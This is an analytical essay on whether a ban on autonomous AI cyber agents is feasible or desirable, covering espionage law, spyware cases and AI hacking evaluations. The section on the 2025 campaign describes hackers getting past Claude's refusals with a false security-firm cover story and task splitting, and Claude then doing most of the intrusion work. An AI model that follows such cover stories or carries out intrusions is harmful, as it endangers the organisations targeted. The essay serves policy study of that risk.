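# Espionage, counterproliferation and the case against banning autonomous cyber weapons

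## What are autonomous cyber agents, and what would a ban on them forbid?

An autonomous cyber agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out a hacking campaign with little or no human direction. It is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, read the results and choose its next step. Governments already hack one another constantly, mostly to steal information and occasionally to sabotage something. They want autonomous agents because the number of skilled people they have limits how much hacking they can do.

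Ee, Rosen and colleagues judged that an international ban on AI agents that break into computers on their own would probably fail. Their 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is titled *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*. One of their reasons is that many governments see legitimate uses for these agents in spying, gathering strategic intelligence, and disrupting other people's weapons programmes. They spend only a few sentences on this argument, but if it is right, states would never try a ban, which is an obvious response to such an alarming technology and the most direct way of keeping it out of the world.

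### How a hacking campaign works

Hackers first need a way in. They may use a stolen password, an employee who opens a malicious attachment, or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its designers never meant to allow. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw. Exploits for flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered ("zero-days") are especially valuable, since nobody has written a fix.

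Intruders rarely want only the first computer they compromise. To stay in the network, they install an implant, which is software that keeps their access open. They look for accounts with more privileges than the one they started with, and they move from machine to machine towards the systems that hold what they came for. Ee and colleagues collected industry averages for ordinary intrusions. Intruders take about 48 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, about 11 hours to try to get into the system that controls accounts across the whole network, and about three days to get data out. Whole campaigns still run for months or years, partly because preparation takes most of that time.

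Cyber operations are classified by what they ultimately do. Cyber espionage copies information and leaves the systems undamaged. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management that came to light in 2015, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks copying the security clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors. A cyber attack disrupts, damages or destroys something, as criminals did in 2021 when they hit Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company. Pre-positioning falls between the two, because a state gains access now so that it could cause disruption later. Until the state uses that access to cause disruption, pre-positioning can look a lot like espionage.

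### The IAPS threshold

Conventional malware follows instructions written in advance, and it stops working once defenders learn to recognise it. An agent can notice that something has failed and try something else. Many AI tools already help human hackers with single tasks, but Ee and colleagues use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, only for an agent that can run a whole campaign against a well-defended network without human supervision. That takes hacking skill and the ability to keep an operation going, which means setting up servers, obtaining computing power and money, coordinating many copies of itself, and avoiding detection and shutdown.

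The paper uses a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, to define how capable an agent must be to qualify. The scale ranks operations by the people and money behind them.

| Level | Who runs operations like this | People, up to | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, over several days | 1 | $1,000 |
| 2 | Lone professionals, over several weeks | 1 | $10,000 |
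| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates | 10 | $1 million |
| 4 | States such as Iran and North Korea, in their standard operations | 100 | $10 million |
| 5 | The US, China and Russia, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 | $1 billion |

A HACCA must reach at least level 3, the equivalent of ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. The definition starts there because that is where hacking turns from opportunistic attacks into campaigns that matter to a national government. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a shorter article by the same team in the online national security journal Just Security, instead describes tens of hackers and a budget of at least $1 million. The difference is small, but a treaty would have to pick one threshold and specify how to compare an AI system with a team of human hackers.

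Ee and colleagues thought that no system yet met the threshold, and guessed that one would between 2028 and 2030. The later date was based on data from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The data suggested that models could complete, half the time, hacking tasks that take a human expert an hour and twenty minutes, and that this length doubled every eight months. At that rate, models would reach tasks that take a month after about seven doublings, in 2030. In February 2026 the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. With that doubling time, the same calculation gives spring 2028, and newer models have since exceeded even the faster trend.

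The institute's larger tests support this. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, on a network with weak defences. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in, in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

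Those conditions matter for the definition, because a HACCA has to get past defenders who are looking for it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by the AI security firm Irregular, found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not break into fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for an earlier model. Models have become much better at breaking in, but it remains unclear whether one can stay hidden for weeks in an actively defended network.

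### Four things a ban could forbid

A "ban" can mean an outright prohibition, which forbids developing, possessing or using a whole class of tools for any purpose. It can also mean a use restriction, which keeps the tools legal but forbids certain targets, effects or ways of using them, or something in between.

Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reported on documents that the US Army's cyber command sent to potential contractors. The documents describe a project codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, which would build agents that navigate an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets there by disabling or deleting them.

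- A ban on development would make the work itself a breach, including trials on a closed practice network, even if the agent never touched a foreign computer.
- A ban on possession would apply once a finished agent sat on an Army server. It would also catch a state that had bought or stolen one and developed nothing.
- A ban on transfer would let the Army build and keep the agent, but not give a copy to an ally or allow the contractor to sell it abroad.
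- A ban on use would leave all of this alone until an operator sent the agent into someone's network.

A broader ban would restrict more legitimate work. Ee and colleagues point out that firms such as XBOW already use AI agents to break into clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A strict ban on development or possession would cover those firms as their agents improved, and perhaps the AI Security Institute's own tests, but a ban on hostile use would affect neither.

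### The legitimate-purpose argument

Ee and colleagues argue against a "blanket prohibition", which most naturally means all four. They write that HACCAs could serve "ostensibly legitimate state purposes". Besides espionage, they name strategic intelligence collection, which is gathering information on another state's intentions, forces and plans to guide national decisions, and counterproliferation, which is action to stop, slow or reverse another party's acquisition of dangerous weapons. They also count campaigns against illicit cyber programmes as counterproliferation. The word "ostensibly" makes this a claim about how governments see their own conduct, which could be true even if the conduct were indefensible.

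Set out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. States have purposes, espionage and counterproliferation among them, that they regard as legitimate.
2. Autonomous agents serve those purposes better than human hackers with conventional tools do.
3. No workable rule can separate agents built for those purposes from agents built as weapons.
4. Therefore states will refuse an outright prohibition, or sign it and cheat.

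The paper asserts the first premise and argues for the second at some length, on the grounds that agents work without rest, run in many copies at once, and have already done most of the work in one espionage campaign that Anthropic, an AI company, attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. I have in effect added the third premise, because the conclusion does not follow without it.

 If inspectors could tell a spying agent from a sabotage agent, states could outlaw the sabotage agents and keep the others.

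Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a state might agree to give up a useful tool. Governments sometimes sign away useful weapons because they would rather nobody had them than everybody did. A state has to weigh what it gains from its own agents against what it could lose to everyone else's, and a country with many poorly protected hospitals and utilities could lose a lot. Its government could reasonably prefer a ban if it trusted other states to comply. The argument therefore depends on states distrusting each other as well as on the agents being useful.

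Ee and colleagues also treat the legitimate-purpose argument as secondary. Their main evidence is that the strategic incentives are strong and that years of UN talks have failed to produce a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. They say legitimate purposes reduce the chances of a ban "further". Others reach the same conclusion without mentioning legitimacy. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that offensive cyber tools are cheap and their use is easy to deny, that a state destroys the value of its exploits by revealing them to an inspector, and that code spreads in a way that nuclear material does not. These obstacles would remain even if the legitimate-purpose argument were refuted.

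### Infeasible or undesirable

Calling a ban infeasible is a prediction that states will not agree to it or will not comply, whereas calling it undesirable is a value judgement that the world would be worse off with the ban even if everyone complied. People easily move from one claim to the other, but the evidence for each is quite different.

ECHOTRIBBLE is evidence about whether a ban is feasible. So is the press reporting, relayed by Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence service, to use its Mythos model in offensive operations. A government that is already buying such tools is unlikely to outlaw them soon. But this doesn't settle whether the Army should want them. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems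 a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous".

Someone who thinks a ban is desirable but infeasible has a reason to work on the politics or settle for a partial ban, while someone who thinks it undesirable has no reason to do either. Predictions that a ban is infeasible can also change, and they can be partly self-fulfilling, since a government that expects its rivals to refuse a ban has one more reason to start building the weapons. Ee and colleagues limit their prediction to "the near term".

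They are more tentative about whether a ban is desirable, writing that one "may be self-defeating insofar as it constrains legitimate uses". Taken literally, this is a bit odd, because a rule is self-defeating only if it leads to more of what it was meant to prevent. A ban could be worthwhile even if it prevented some legitimate uses.

That could happen here in two ways, both of which build on Ee and colleagues' wider argument. Counterproliferation, as they use the word, includes operations against illicit cyber programmes. If a criminal group or a state outside the treaty built a dangerous agent, the countries that had kept the ban would have given up one means of disrupting it. A ban could also weaken defence. Nobody yet knows how to recognise a HACCA inside a network, and Ee and colleagues suggest running such agents and their precursors in controlled settings to learn what traces they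 leave. A ban on development would stop that research in the states that obeyed it, but would not stop the people those states were trying to catch.

Neither worry is decisive. A treaty could exempt research on closed networks, which would address most of the worry about defence. The counterproliferation worry is harder to address with an exemption, because it concerns real operations against real targets, but it holds only if those operations require an autonomous agent. Human hackers have disrupted other people's programmes before, and a ban on autonomous agents would not stop them from doing it again.

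## Why do states treat spying on each other as legitimate?

In June 2015 James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect in the Office of Personnel Management breach, which had exposed the records of about 21.5 million people. "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," he said, adding that American spies would not have hesitated given the same chance.

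The first premise of the legitimate-purpose argument is that governments in general hate being spied on but don't think the spy has done anything they wouldn't do themselves. International law partly supports this attitude.

### The law of peacetime espionage

No general treaty forbids states from spying on each other in peacetime. Nearly every state makes spying within its territory a crime, so a government hacker usually breaks the target country's law while obeying the law at home. Lawyers have traditionally held that international law does not regulate espionage, according to *Peacetime cyber espionage*, an entry in the online legal toolkit of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence. In The Cipher Brief's interview *Existing International Law Applies Online and Offline*, an international lawyer said that espionage is not prohibited and that all states do it to some extent.

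Treaties on diplomatic and consular relations limit how states may spy. They make official correspondence inviolable and require diplomats to respect their host's laws. CCDCOE's *Scenario 02* applies these rules to a hypothetical case in which one state hacks the official email accounts of another state's consular officers. The intrusion is unlawful even though such intrusions are common. Common practice can change international law only if states believe they have a right to act that way, and here the victims condemn the spying while the spying states offer no legal defence of it.

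The most influential attempt to apply the general rules to hacking is the Tallinn Manual. Jensen (2018) recounts in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that a major cyber incident in Estonia in 2007 led the Tallinn centre to host a group of experts over several years. The manual they wrote is not binding, but governments and lawyers often argue over it. Under Rule 32 of the 2017 edition, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method might. Most of the experts thought that espionage would not excuse the damage if, for example, intruders crashed a hospital's computers while copying its files, but a minority thought that it does excuse some otherwise unlawful operations.

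They also disagreed about extreme cases. Most held that remote copying is lawful no matter how much it harms the victim, while a few made an exception for something like stealing nuclear launch codes. Most also thought that an agent who enters a country and plugs a USB stick into a government machine violates that country's sovereignty, even though stealing the same files over the internet does not. The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations* noted that greater clarity would depend on states themselves.

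### Is breaking in already a violation?

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another's territory unless some rule permits it. States disagree about whether Britain exercises power in Kenya when a British spy in London copies files from a server in Nairobi.

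In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, a speech he gave as British attorney general, Wright (2018) called sovereignty fundamental but denied that it creates a specific rule against entering foreign networks. In the British view, a peacetime intrusion breaks the law if it amounts to intervention, which means coercing another state over matters it has a right to decide for itself. In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech she gave as attorney general, Braverman listed examples such as shutting down hospital computers or altering an election count. She contrasted coercion with "more routine and legitimate information-gathering", so at least one government has publicly used the word "legitimate". Wright also said that every state has a right to develop its own offensive cyber capability, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on developing autonomous agents.

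Few governments share the British theory. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, Schmitt (2020) found no other state that had publicly adopted it, though the US Defense Department's top lawyer had shown some sympathy for it. When NATO's doctrine on cyberspace operations treated sovereignty as a rule, Britain entered a reservation.

Several states that reject the British theory, among them the US and Germany, still agree with Britain about most spying. They hold that an intrusion violates sovereignty only if it does some harm, such as damaging equipment or stopping it from working, and quietly copying data does neither.

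France went further in 2019, when its armed forces ministry declared that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty, in a paper reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*. Schmitt called France's position extremely broad and suspected that other states would avoid it because it could bar their own operations. But French officials grade incidents from 0 to 5, and which rule an operation breaks depends on how serious its effects are or how far it intrudes, according to Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019). This leaves them free to call a small theft of files a breach and do very little about it.

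The African Union took the strictest position in January 2024, in a text reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*. It declared that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, whether or not it causes harm. It argued that a harm threshold would in practice favour the most powerful states, because states' capabilities differ so widely. In 2018 *Le Monde* had reported that computers in the Union's own headquarters, which China built, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied the report.

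*The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024) counts only France, Iran and Switzerland as having endorsed the strict view before the African Union, which speaks for 55 members, did so. Most states with a published position held that an intrusion had to cause some harm to violate sovereignty.

Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, makes the fullest case that cyber espionage violates sovereignty. Terry argues that sovereignty is a general rule, so it covers new technology unless states create an exception, and that a violation has never required damage. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the US in 2023, American officials called it a clear violation of sovereignty without claiming that it had harmed anything. Police who investigate a crime in a foreign country without permission also violate its sovereignty, even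 if they break nothing. Anyone who thinks cyber espionage is an exception must show that states generally accept it as one, and Terry thinks nobody can do so after the African statement.

The argument about the general rule is strong, but the evidence about what states accept is more mixed. Terry counts China and Russia on the strict side because they objected to a treaty clause that lets one state access computer data in another without its consent. Their objection shows what they think when others want access to their data, but it is little evidence of whether they think their own hackers are breaking the law. Neither view seems to be settled among states, so a government can call its own spying lawful and a rival's spying a violation.

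Using an autonomous agent does not change the legal test. Schmitt argues that the state is responsible for the agent as it would be for any other tool, and that legality depends on the effect on the target. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, agrees that autonomy raises no wholly new legal issue, but warns that it makes unintended effects more likely. This matters most to governments that rely on the harm threshold. They consider their spying lawful only if it damages nothing, and an agent that chooses its own steps may damage something its operators meant to leave alone.

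### Who approves an operation

The law of armed conflict places few limits on intelligence agencies because they do most of their work outside armed conflict, when that law does not apply. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare, but an agent that copies a foreign ministry's email in peacetime is none of these. Even in wartime, France does not class general intelligence-gathering as an attack, although the law's general principles still apply to it.

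Agencies therefore depend mainly on permission from their own governments, which often regard an operation as legitimate if the right official has approved it. A US president must approve a covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In Britain, section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows a minister to authorise acts abroad that British law would otherwise punish. These procedures can be demanding, but they protect the state from its own officials and give no say to the people whose files it copies.

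It also means that a ban written only for warfare would miss the agencies with the most use for autonomous hackers.

### How spying might keep the peace

The best argument for the legitimacy of espionage is that it helps states defend themselves. The UN Charter recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack, and a state cannot use that right well without some idea of what its rivals are planning. Ignorance is also dangerous because a government that knows little about a rival's forces tends to assume the worst and arm accordingly.

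The standard examples come from the Cold War. In the mid-1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range bombers, but U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956, and the pictures showed far fewer bombers than expected. A scare over missiles ended in much the same way. By September 1961 American analysts using satellite photographs estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers. In 1983 Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, reported that Soviet officials feared a NATO exercise might be cover for a real attack. Historians still argue about how serious the danger was, but Western leaders learned that the Soviets were more frightened than they had supposed.

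Spying can also help states check whether others are keeping a treaty. Some writers also argue that a country can respond carefully to a cyberattack only if it has studied the attacker's networks in advance. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, reasons that there may be no time to do this once an attack begins, and that a badly informed response could harm civilians or third countries. He concludes that espionage for this purpose is "not merely permitted, but required" where it is feasible, though he acknowledges that this is partly a proposal for what the law should become. One of his examples, the honey pot, is a decoy file that attracts intruders and doesn't require the defender to break into another network.

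Some evidence suggests that states treat cyber operations in general as a fairly mild form of competition. *Cyber red flags*, from the European technology policy think tank interface, cites research describing them as "pressure relief", limited actions that defuse tension without settling the dispute.

Spying could still cause a crisis during the Cold War, however. The U-2 flights plainly violated Soviet airspace, and when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, the dispute wrecked a summit in Paris. A government that discovers an intruder in its networks may react at least as badly, especially as it can't be sure that the intruder is only collecting information.

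Governments also use the argument to defend more spying than it supports. It justifies strategic intelligence collection, but is a much weaker defence of stealing a foreign company's designs or a dissident's messages. Both are also espionage, and states have tried to distinguish at least one of them from other spying.

### The 2015 understanding between the US and China

By 2014 the US had decided that some Chinese hacking went beyond normal spying. That May, prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American firms, including US Steel and the nuclear company Westinghouse. In April 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from what they stole. Officials were preparing to impose them as President Xi's September visit approached.

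On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced an understanding that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets or other confidential business information over computer networks with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The governments also agreed to respond to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, set up a hotline, and hold ministerial talks twice a year. The understanding was a political commitment without inspectors or penalties.

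Whether a theft breaks the pledge depends on what the thief intends to do with the information. A Chinese agency could copy the plans of an American fighter jet to help its air force without breaking the pledge, but it could not steal a turbine design for a Chinese manufacturer. The pledge did not restrict intelligence collection, so it did not cover the personnel office breach. Both governments could condemn commercial theft without giving up any spying for national security. The G20 countries adopted a similar pledge that November, though CCDCOE reports that, in the prevailing view, customary law still does not prohibit commercial theft.

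Security companies gave different accounts of what happened next. FireEye, an American company, reported in June 2016 on 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it linked to China. The number of break-ins active in a given month had fallen from about sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. CrowdStrike, a competitor, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the next day.

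FireEye's figures show a real fall, but they are poor evidence that the understanding caused it. The decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye pointed to other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the publicity that earlier hacks had received. It also counted only the break-ins it could see, so a smaller number of more careful hackers would have looked as if they had stopped. The US threat of sanctions may have mattered as much as the understanding that followed it.

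China's conduct later worsened. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the 2015 agreement, although attacks had fallen dramatically since that year. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign that had reached more than 45 technology companies, and accused them of working with China's Ministry of State Security. US officials said the campaign broke the agreement, and China denied the charges.

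This mixed record is roughly what one would expect from a rule about purpose, because purpose is hard to prove. A victim can often work out which files an intruder copied, but it is much harder to show that a ministry then gave them to a favoured company, and harder still to show that it intended to when it took them. Still, the understanding seems to have reduced the most blatant theft for two or three years. It also shows that states can ban one use of espionage while openly keeping the others, so long as they are willing to give up the banned use.

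### Pegasus

Purpose is also a weak safeguard inside a single country. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone, reads its messages and can switch on its microphone. NSO sells it only to governments and says they may use it only against serious crime and terrorism, a purpose few people would object to.

In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages promising secrets about torture in Emirati prisons. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that the link would have installed the Pegasus spyware through three previously unknown flaws in the iPhone. In 2017 Citizen Lab found that someone had sent Pegasus links to a nutrition scientist and two campaigners who supported Mexico's tax on sugary drinks. It also found that Pegasus operators had hacked the phone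 of Krzysztof Brejza 33 times in 2019, while he was running the Polish opposition's election campaign. In 2021 Reuters reported that Pegasus had reached the phones of at least nine US State Department employees, most of whom worked in Uganda or on issues related to it.

The software did not change between a terrorism case and an election campaign. Its operators simply entered a different phone number.

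Defenders of such tools reply that misuse calls for better oversight. Police also abuse wiretaps, and most people want wiretaps controlled by judges, not abolished. In 2019, WhatsApp accused NSO of targeting about 1,400 WhatsApp users' phones, and Citizen Lab identified more than 100 of those users as journalists, activists and other members of civil society. That is a scandal, but the defenders' argument has some support, because the public knows nothing about many of the other targets and some of them may have been terrorists.

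Oversight already existed in many of these cases. Israel's defence ministry licensed the exports, and NSO says it vetted its customers. In Spain, the head of the intelligence service told a parliamentary committee in 2022 that her agency had spied on 18 Catalan separatists with a court's approval, whereas Citizen Lab had counted at least 65 people who had been targeted. She lost her job. After Poland's government changed, its new justice minister reported that the state had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Both countries learned a good deal about the spying, but only afterwards, and in Poland only after an election. Governments have since begun to negotiate voluntary limits on commercial spyware in the Pall Mall Process.

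Pegasus is an imperfect comparison for foreign espionage, since many of its victims lived under the government that was watching them. If anything, this difference weakens the oversight reply. Brejza could complain to Polish courts, journalists and voters. When a foreign agency copies someone's files, that person can rarely do any of this and may never find out.

This shows that a good purpose is a poor guide to how a tool's owner will use it, not that hunting terrorists or watching a rival's missiles is illegitimate. A government that justifies autonomous agents as tools for counterterrorism or early warning still has to explain what would stop its officials from using them against anyone else.

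### Tolerated or legitimate?

Governments caught spying almost never claim a right to do it, as they could if spying were fully legitimate. Terry cites Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany's finding that no state accused of violating another's sovereignty in cyberspace had claimed to be entitled to do so. Accused governments usually deny the accusation, and the victim expels a few diplomats while its own spies carry on. The phrase that interface quotes for national-security espionage, "implicitly, if begrudgingly, accepted", fits this behaviour much better than "legitimate" does.

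States' tolerance of spying is enough to support the first premise, because a government that spies and expects others to spy will be reluctant to give up a good spying tool, whether or not it could defend the practice in court. But tolerance doesn't support the further claim that a ban would be wrong because it would interfere with something states have a right to do. Britain comes closest to asserting such a right, and the African Union's members have collectively denied that it exists.

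States' tolerance for spying also has limits. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a back door in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, an American company. About 18,000 customers installed it, but the spies exploited only nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. As far as anyone has shown, they only copied information. The US nevertheless expelled ten diplomats and imposed sanctions in April 2021. The White House objected to the scope of the operation and the burden it put on the private companies that had to clean up.

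In 2015 James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, was ready to salute the theft of 21.5 million people's records from the Office of Personnel Management. Six years later the US punished the SolarWinds operation, which also looked like ordinary espionage, partly because it had affected so many bystanders. Autonomous agents would make operations that broad easier to carry out, because an agency could enter far more networks than its staff could manage by hand.

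## Why would long espionage operations need autonomous tools?

The spies behind the SolarWinds operation exploited fewer than one in a hundred of the networks open to them. They were partly being careful, because each break-in increases the risk of getting caught. But someone also has to work inside each network for weeks or months, and even Russian intelligence has a limited number of people who can do that quietly.

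The second premise of the legitimate-purpose argument is that autonomous agents would do this job better than human hackers with conventional tools. Agents would clearly make some parts of spying cheaper, but spies may not need them to work without supervision, as the IAPS definition of a HACCA requires.

### What makes a long operation expensive

Breaking in is often quicker than keeping access, which spies must do without setting off an alarm while the target replaces computers, changes passwords and updates software. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting limit a "human ceiling", which depends on how quickly analysts choose targets, how quickly operators write exploits, and how many campaigns one team can keep going. Russia seems to have reached this ceiling in 2022. Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment,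 a US think tank, who found that Russian hacking in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the invasion, as the hackers used up what they had prepared.

Agents would raise this ceiling, but the ceiling matters less for spying than for war. Bahrami and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds hacking agents, are mainly concerned with attacks that have to work on a particular day and then work again, whereas the theft from the Office of Personnel Management only had to succeed once. They acknowledge that hackers already have a good record at espionage.

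Spies also risk exposure whenever an implant contacts its operators. Implants need instructions and stolen files have to leave the network, so defenders look for computers that are communicating with places they shouldn't. The SolarWinds implant waited up to two weeks before contacting anyone, then disguised its messages as the software's routine traffic. Once investigators knew which internet domain it used, they could search old records for other victims. An implant that made its own decisions would need fewer instructions, and if it could also judge which files mattered, it could send back only those. Just Security describes such implants as "forward-deployed analysts".

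But most of today's agents rely on a model in a data centre, because a powerful model needs far more computing power than an office computer has. The agent has to send each result there before it gets its next command, which can produce more traffic than a patient human would. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes PROMPTSTEAL, a program that Russian hackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025 and that had to query a language model over the internet. A quieter implant would have to carry a small model with it, and small models are worse at the judgements that would make such an implant useful.

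Some of the most valuable networks have no internet connection. Spies usually reach them through a USB stick that an employee carries in. In 2021 ESET, a Slovak security company, reviewed 17 known sets of tools for attacking isolated networks and found that all of them relied on USB drives. Operators can't easily steer an implant inside such a network, so they have to guess in advance what it will find. An autonomous agent's ability to improvise would help a lot, but the files would still have to come out on someone's USB stick. Spies have also managed without agents. In 2015 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a tool that hid its operators' commands on USB sticks, so that instructions went in and results came out whenever an employee carried one across.

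Finally, someone has to read what the spies have taken. *SmartBook* (2023), a study of software that drafts reports for intelligence analysts, describes analysts with too much information to think about any of it in depth. Language models could take over much of this work. Kruus and colleagues argue in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* (2025) that AI models are on course to combine satellite pictures, phone location records, social media posts and written documents into one system that officials can question directly, though their test of how much existing models help was only preliminary. Even fairly old models are good enough to narrow down what a person then reads. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the research, reports that GPT-4 picked out cybersecurity posts on Twitter with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

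Analysis of collected material may be where AI changes spying most, but it is a weak argument against banning autonomous cyber agents. A model can read stolen email without breaking into any system, and governments can buy or openly collect much of the material that Kruus and colleagues have in mind. A government could accept a ban on agents that hack and still use AI to read everything its human hackers collect.

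### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

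The hackers wrote a program that divided each break-in into small jobs, such as mapping a network or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. The program tracked the results and assigned the next job. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the hackers told it that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. Each job looked innocent by itself. The hackers built the system that connected their tools, but nearly all the tools were standard ones that professional testers use.

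People stepped in mainly before Claude attacked a weakness it had found, before it used stolen passwords to go further, and before it took data out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database, sorting the contents by intelligence value and writing a summary, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the result. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The hackers then seem to have passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

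Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its findings. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors are particularly bad in espionage, because a government that believes an invented finding may be worse off than one that has found nothing.

Anthropic eventually noticed the hackers because their activity was so persistent. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. It could do this because the hackers had run their operation on an American company's service. Other spies can avoid this exposure by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machines. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four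 to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

Foreign agencies have another reason to run their own models. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, the US government ordered Anthropic in mid-2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, and the order in practice cut off every customer.

### Five to ten times as many campaigns?

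An agency with 100 hackers can run 20 campaigns at once if each campaign needs five of them. If autonomous agents do 80% of the work, each campaign needs one person and the agency can run 100. If they do 90%, one person can handle two campaigns and the agency can run 200. In general, if agents do a share *s* of the work, the same staff can run 1/(1 − *s*) times as many campaigns.

A small change in the share makes a large difference, and the share is only a rough estimate. Anthropic based it on things like the number and speed of the hackers' requests, which are a poor guide to how many hours human hackers would have needed for the same work.

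The calculation also treats every hour of human time as interchangeable. Suppose that each five-person team has four operators and one experienced leader who makes the important decisions. Agents can replace the operators, but the agency still has only 20 leaders, so it can run only 20 campaigns until it has trained some of its 80 idle operators to lead. The Chinese hackers kept the important decisions for themselves.

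Checking the agents takes time too. If checking adds a tenth of the original work to every campaign, people's share rises from 20% to 30% in the first case, and the agency can run about 3.3 times as many campaigns, instead of 5 times as many. In the second case, people's share rises from 10% to 20%, and the agency can run 5 times as many campaigns, instead of 10 times as many.

More campaigns also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose each campaign has a 5% chance of being discovered in a year, and discovering one exposes all the others because they share tools or accounts. An agency with 20 campaigns then has a 64% chance of losing them all within the year, and with 100 campaigns the chance is over 99%. The 2025 hackers had this problem, since Anthropic could act against the whole campaign from one place. An agency can protect itself by keeping its campaigns separate, but building separate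 tools and servers for each one takes more work, even if AI agents can do some of it.

An agency also has a limited number of targets worth the trouble. It presumably already spies on the 20 networks it cares about most, and it will learn less from the hundredth than from the first. Some campaigns last for months because the information takes that long to appear. An agency can't steal the minutes of a meeting before it happens, and although autonomous agents lower the cost of waiting, they don't shorten the wait.

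The $50 test run that Thesis9 described suggests that computing power is the smallest of these problems. Overall, two or three times as many useful campaigns seems a more sensible guess than five or ten. That would still be a big advantage. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect it to help states with few skilled hackers, though they point out that the group behind the 2025 campaign was already highly capable.

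### What governments were doing in 2026

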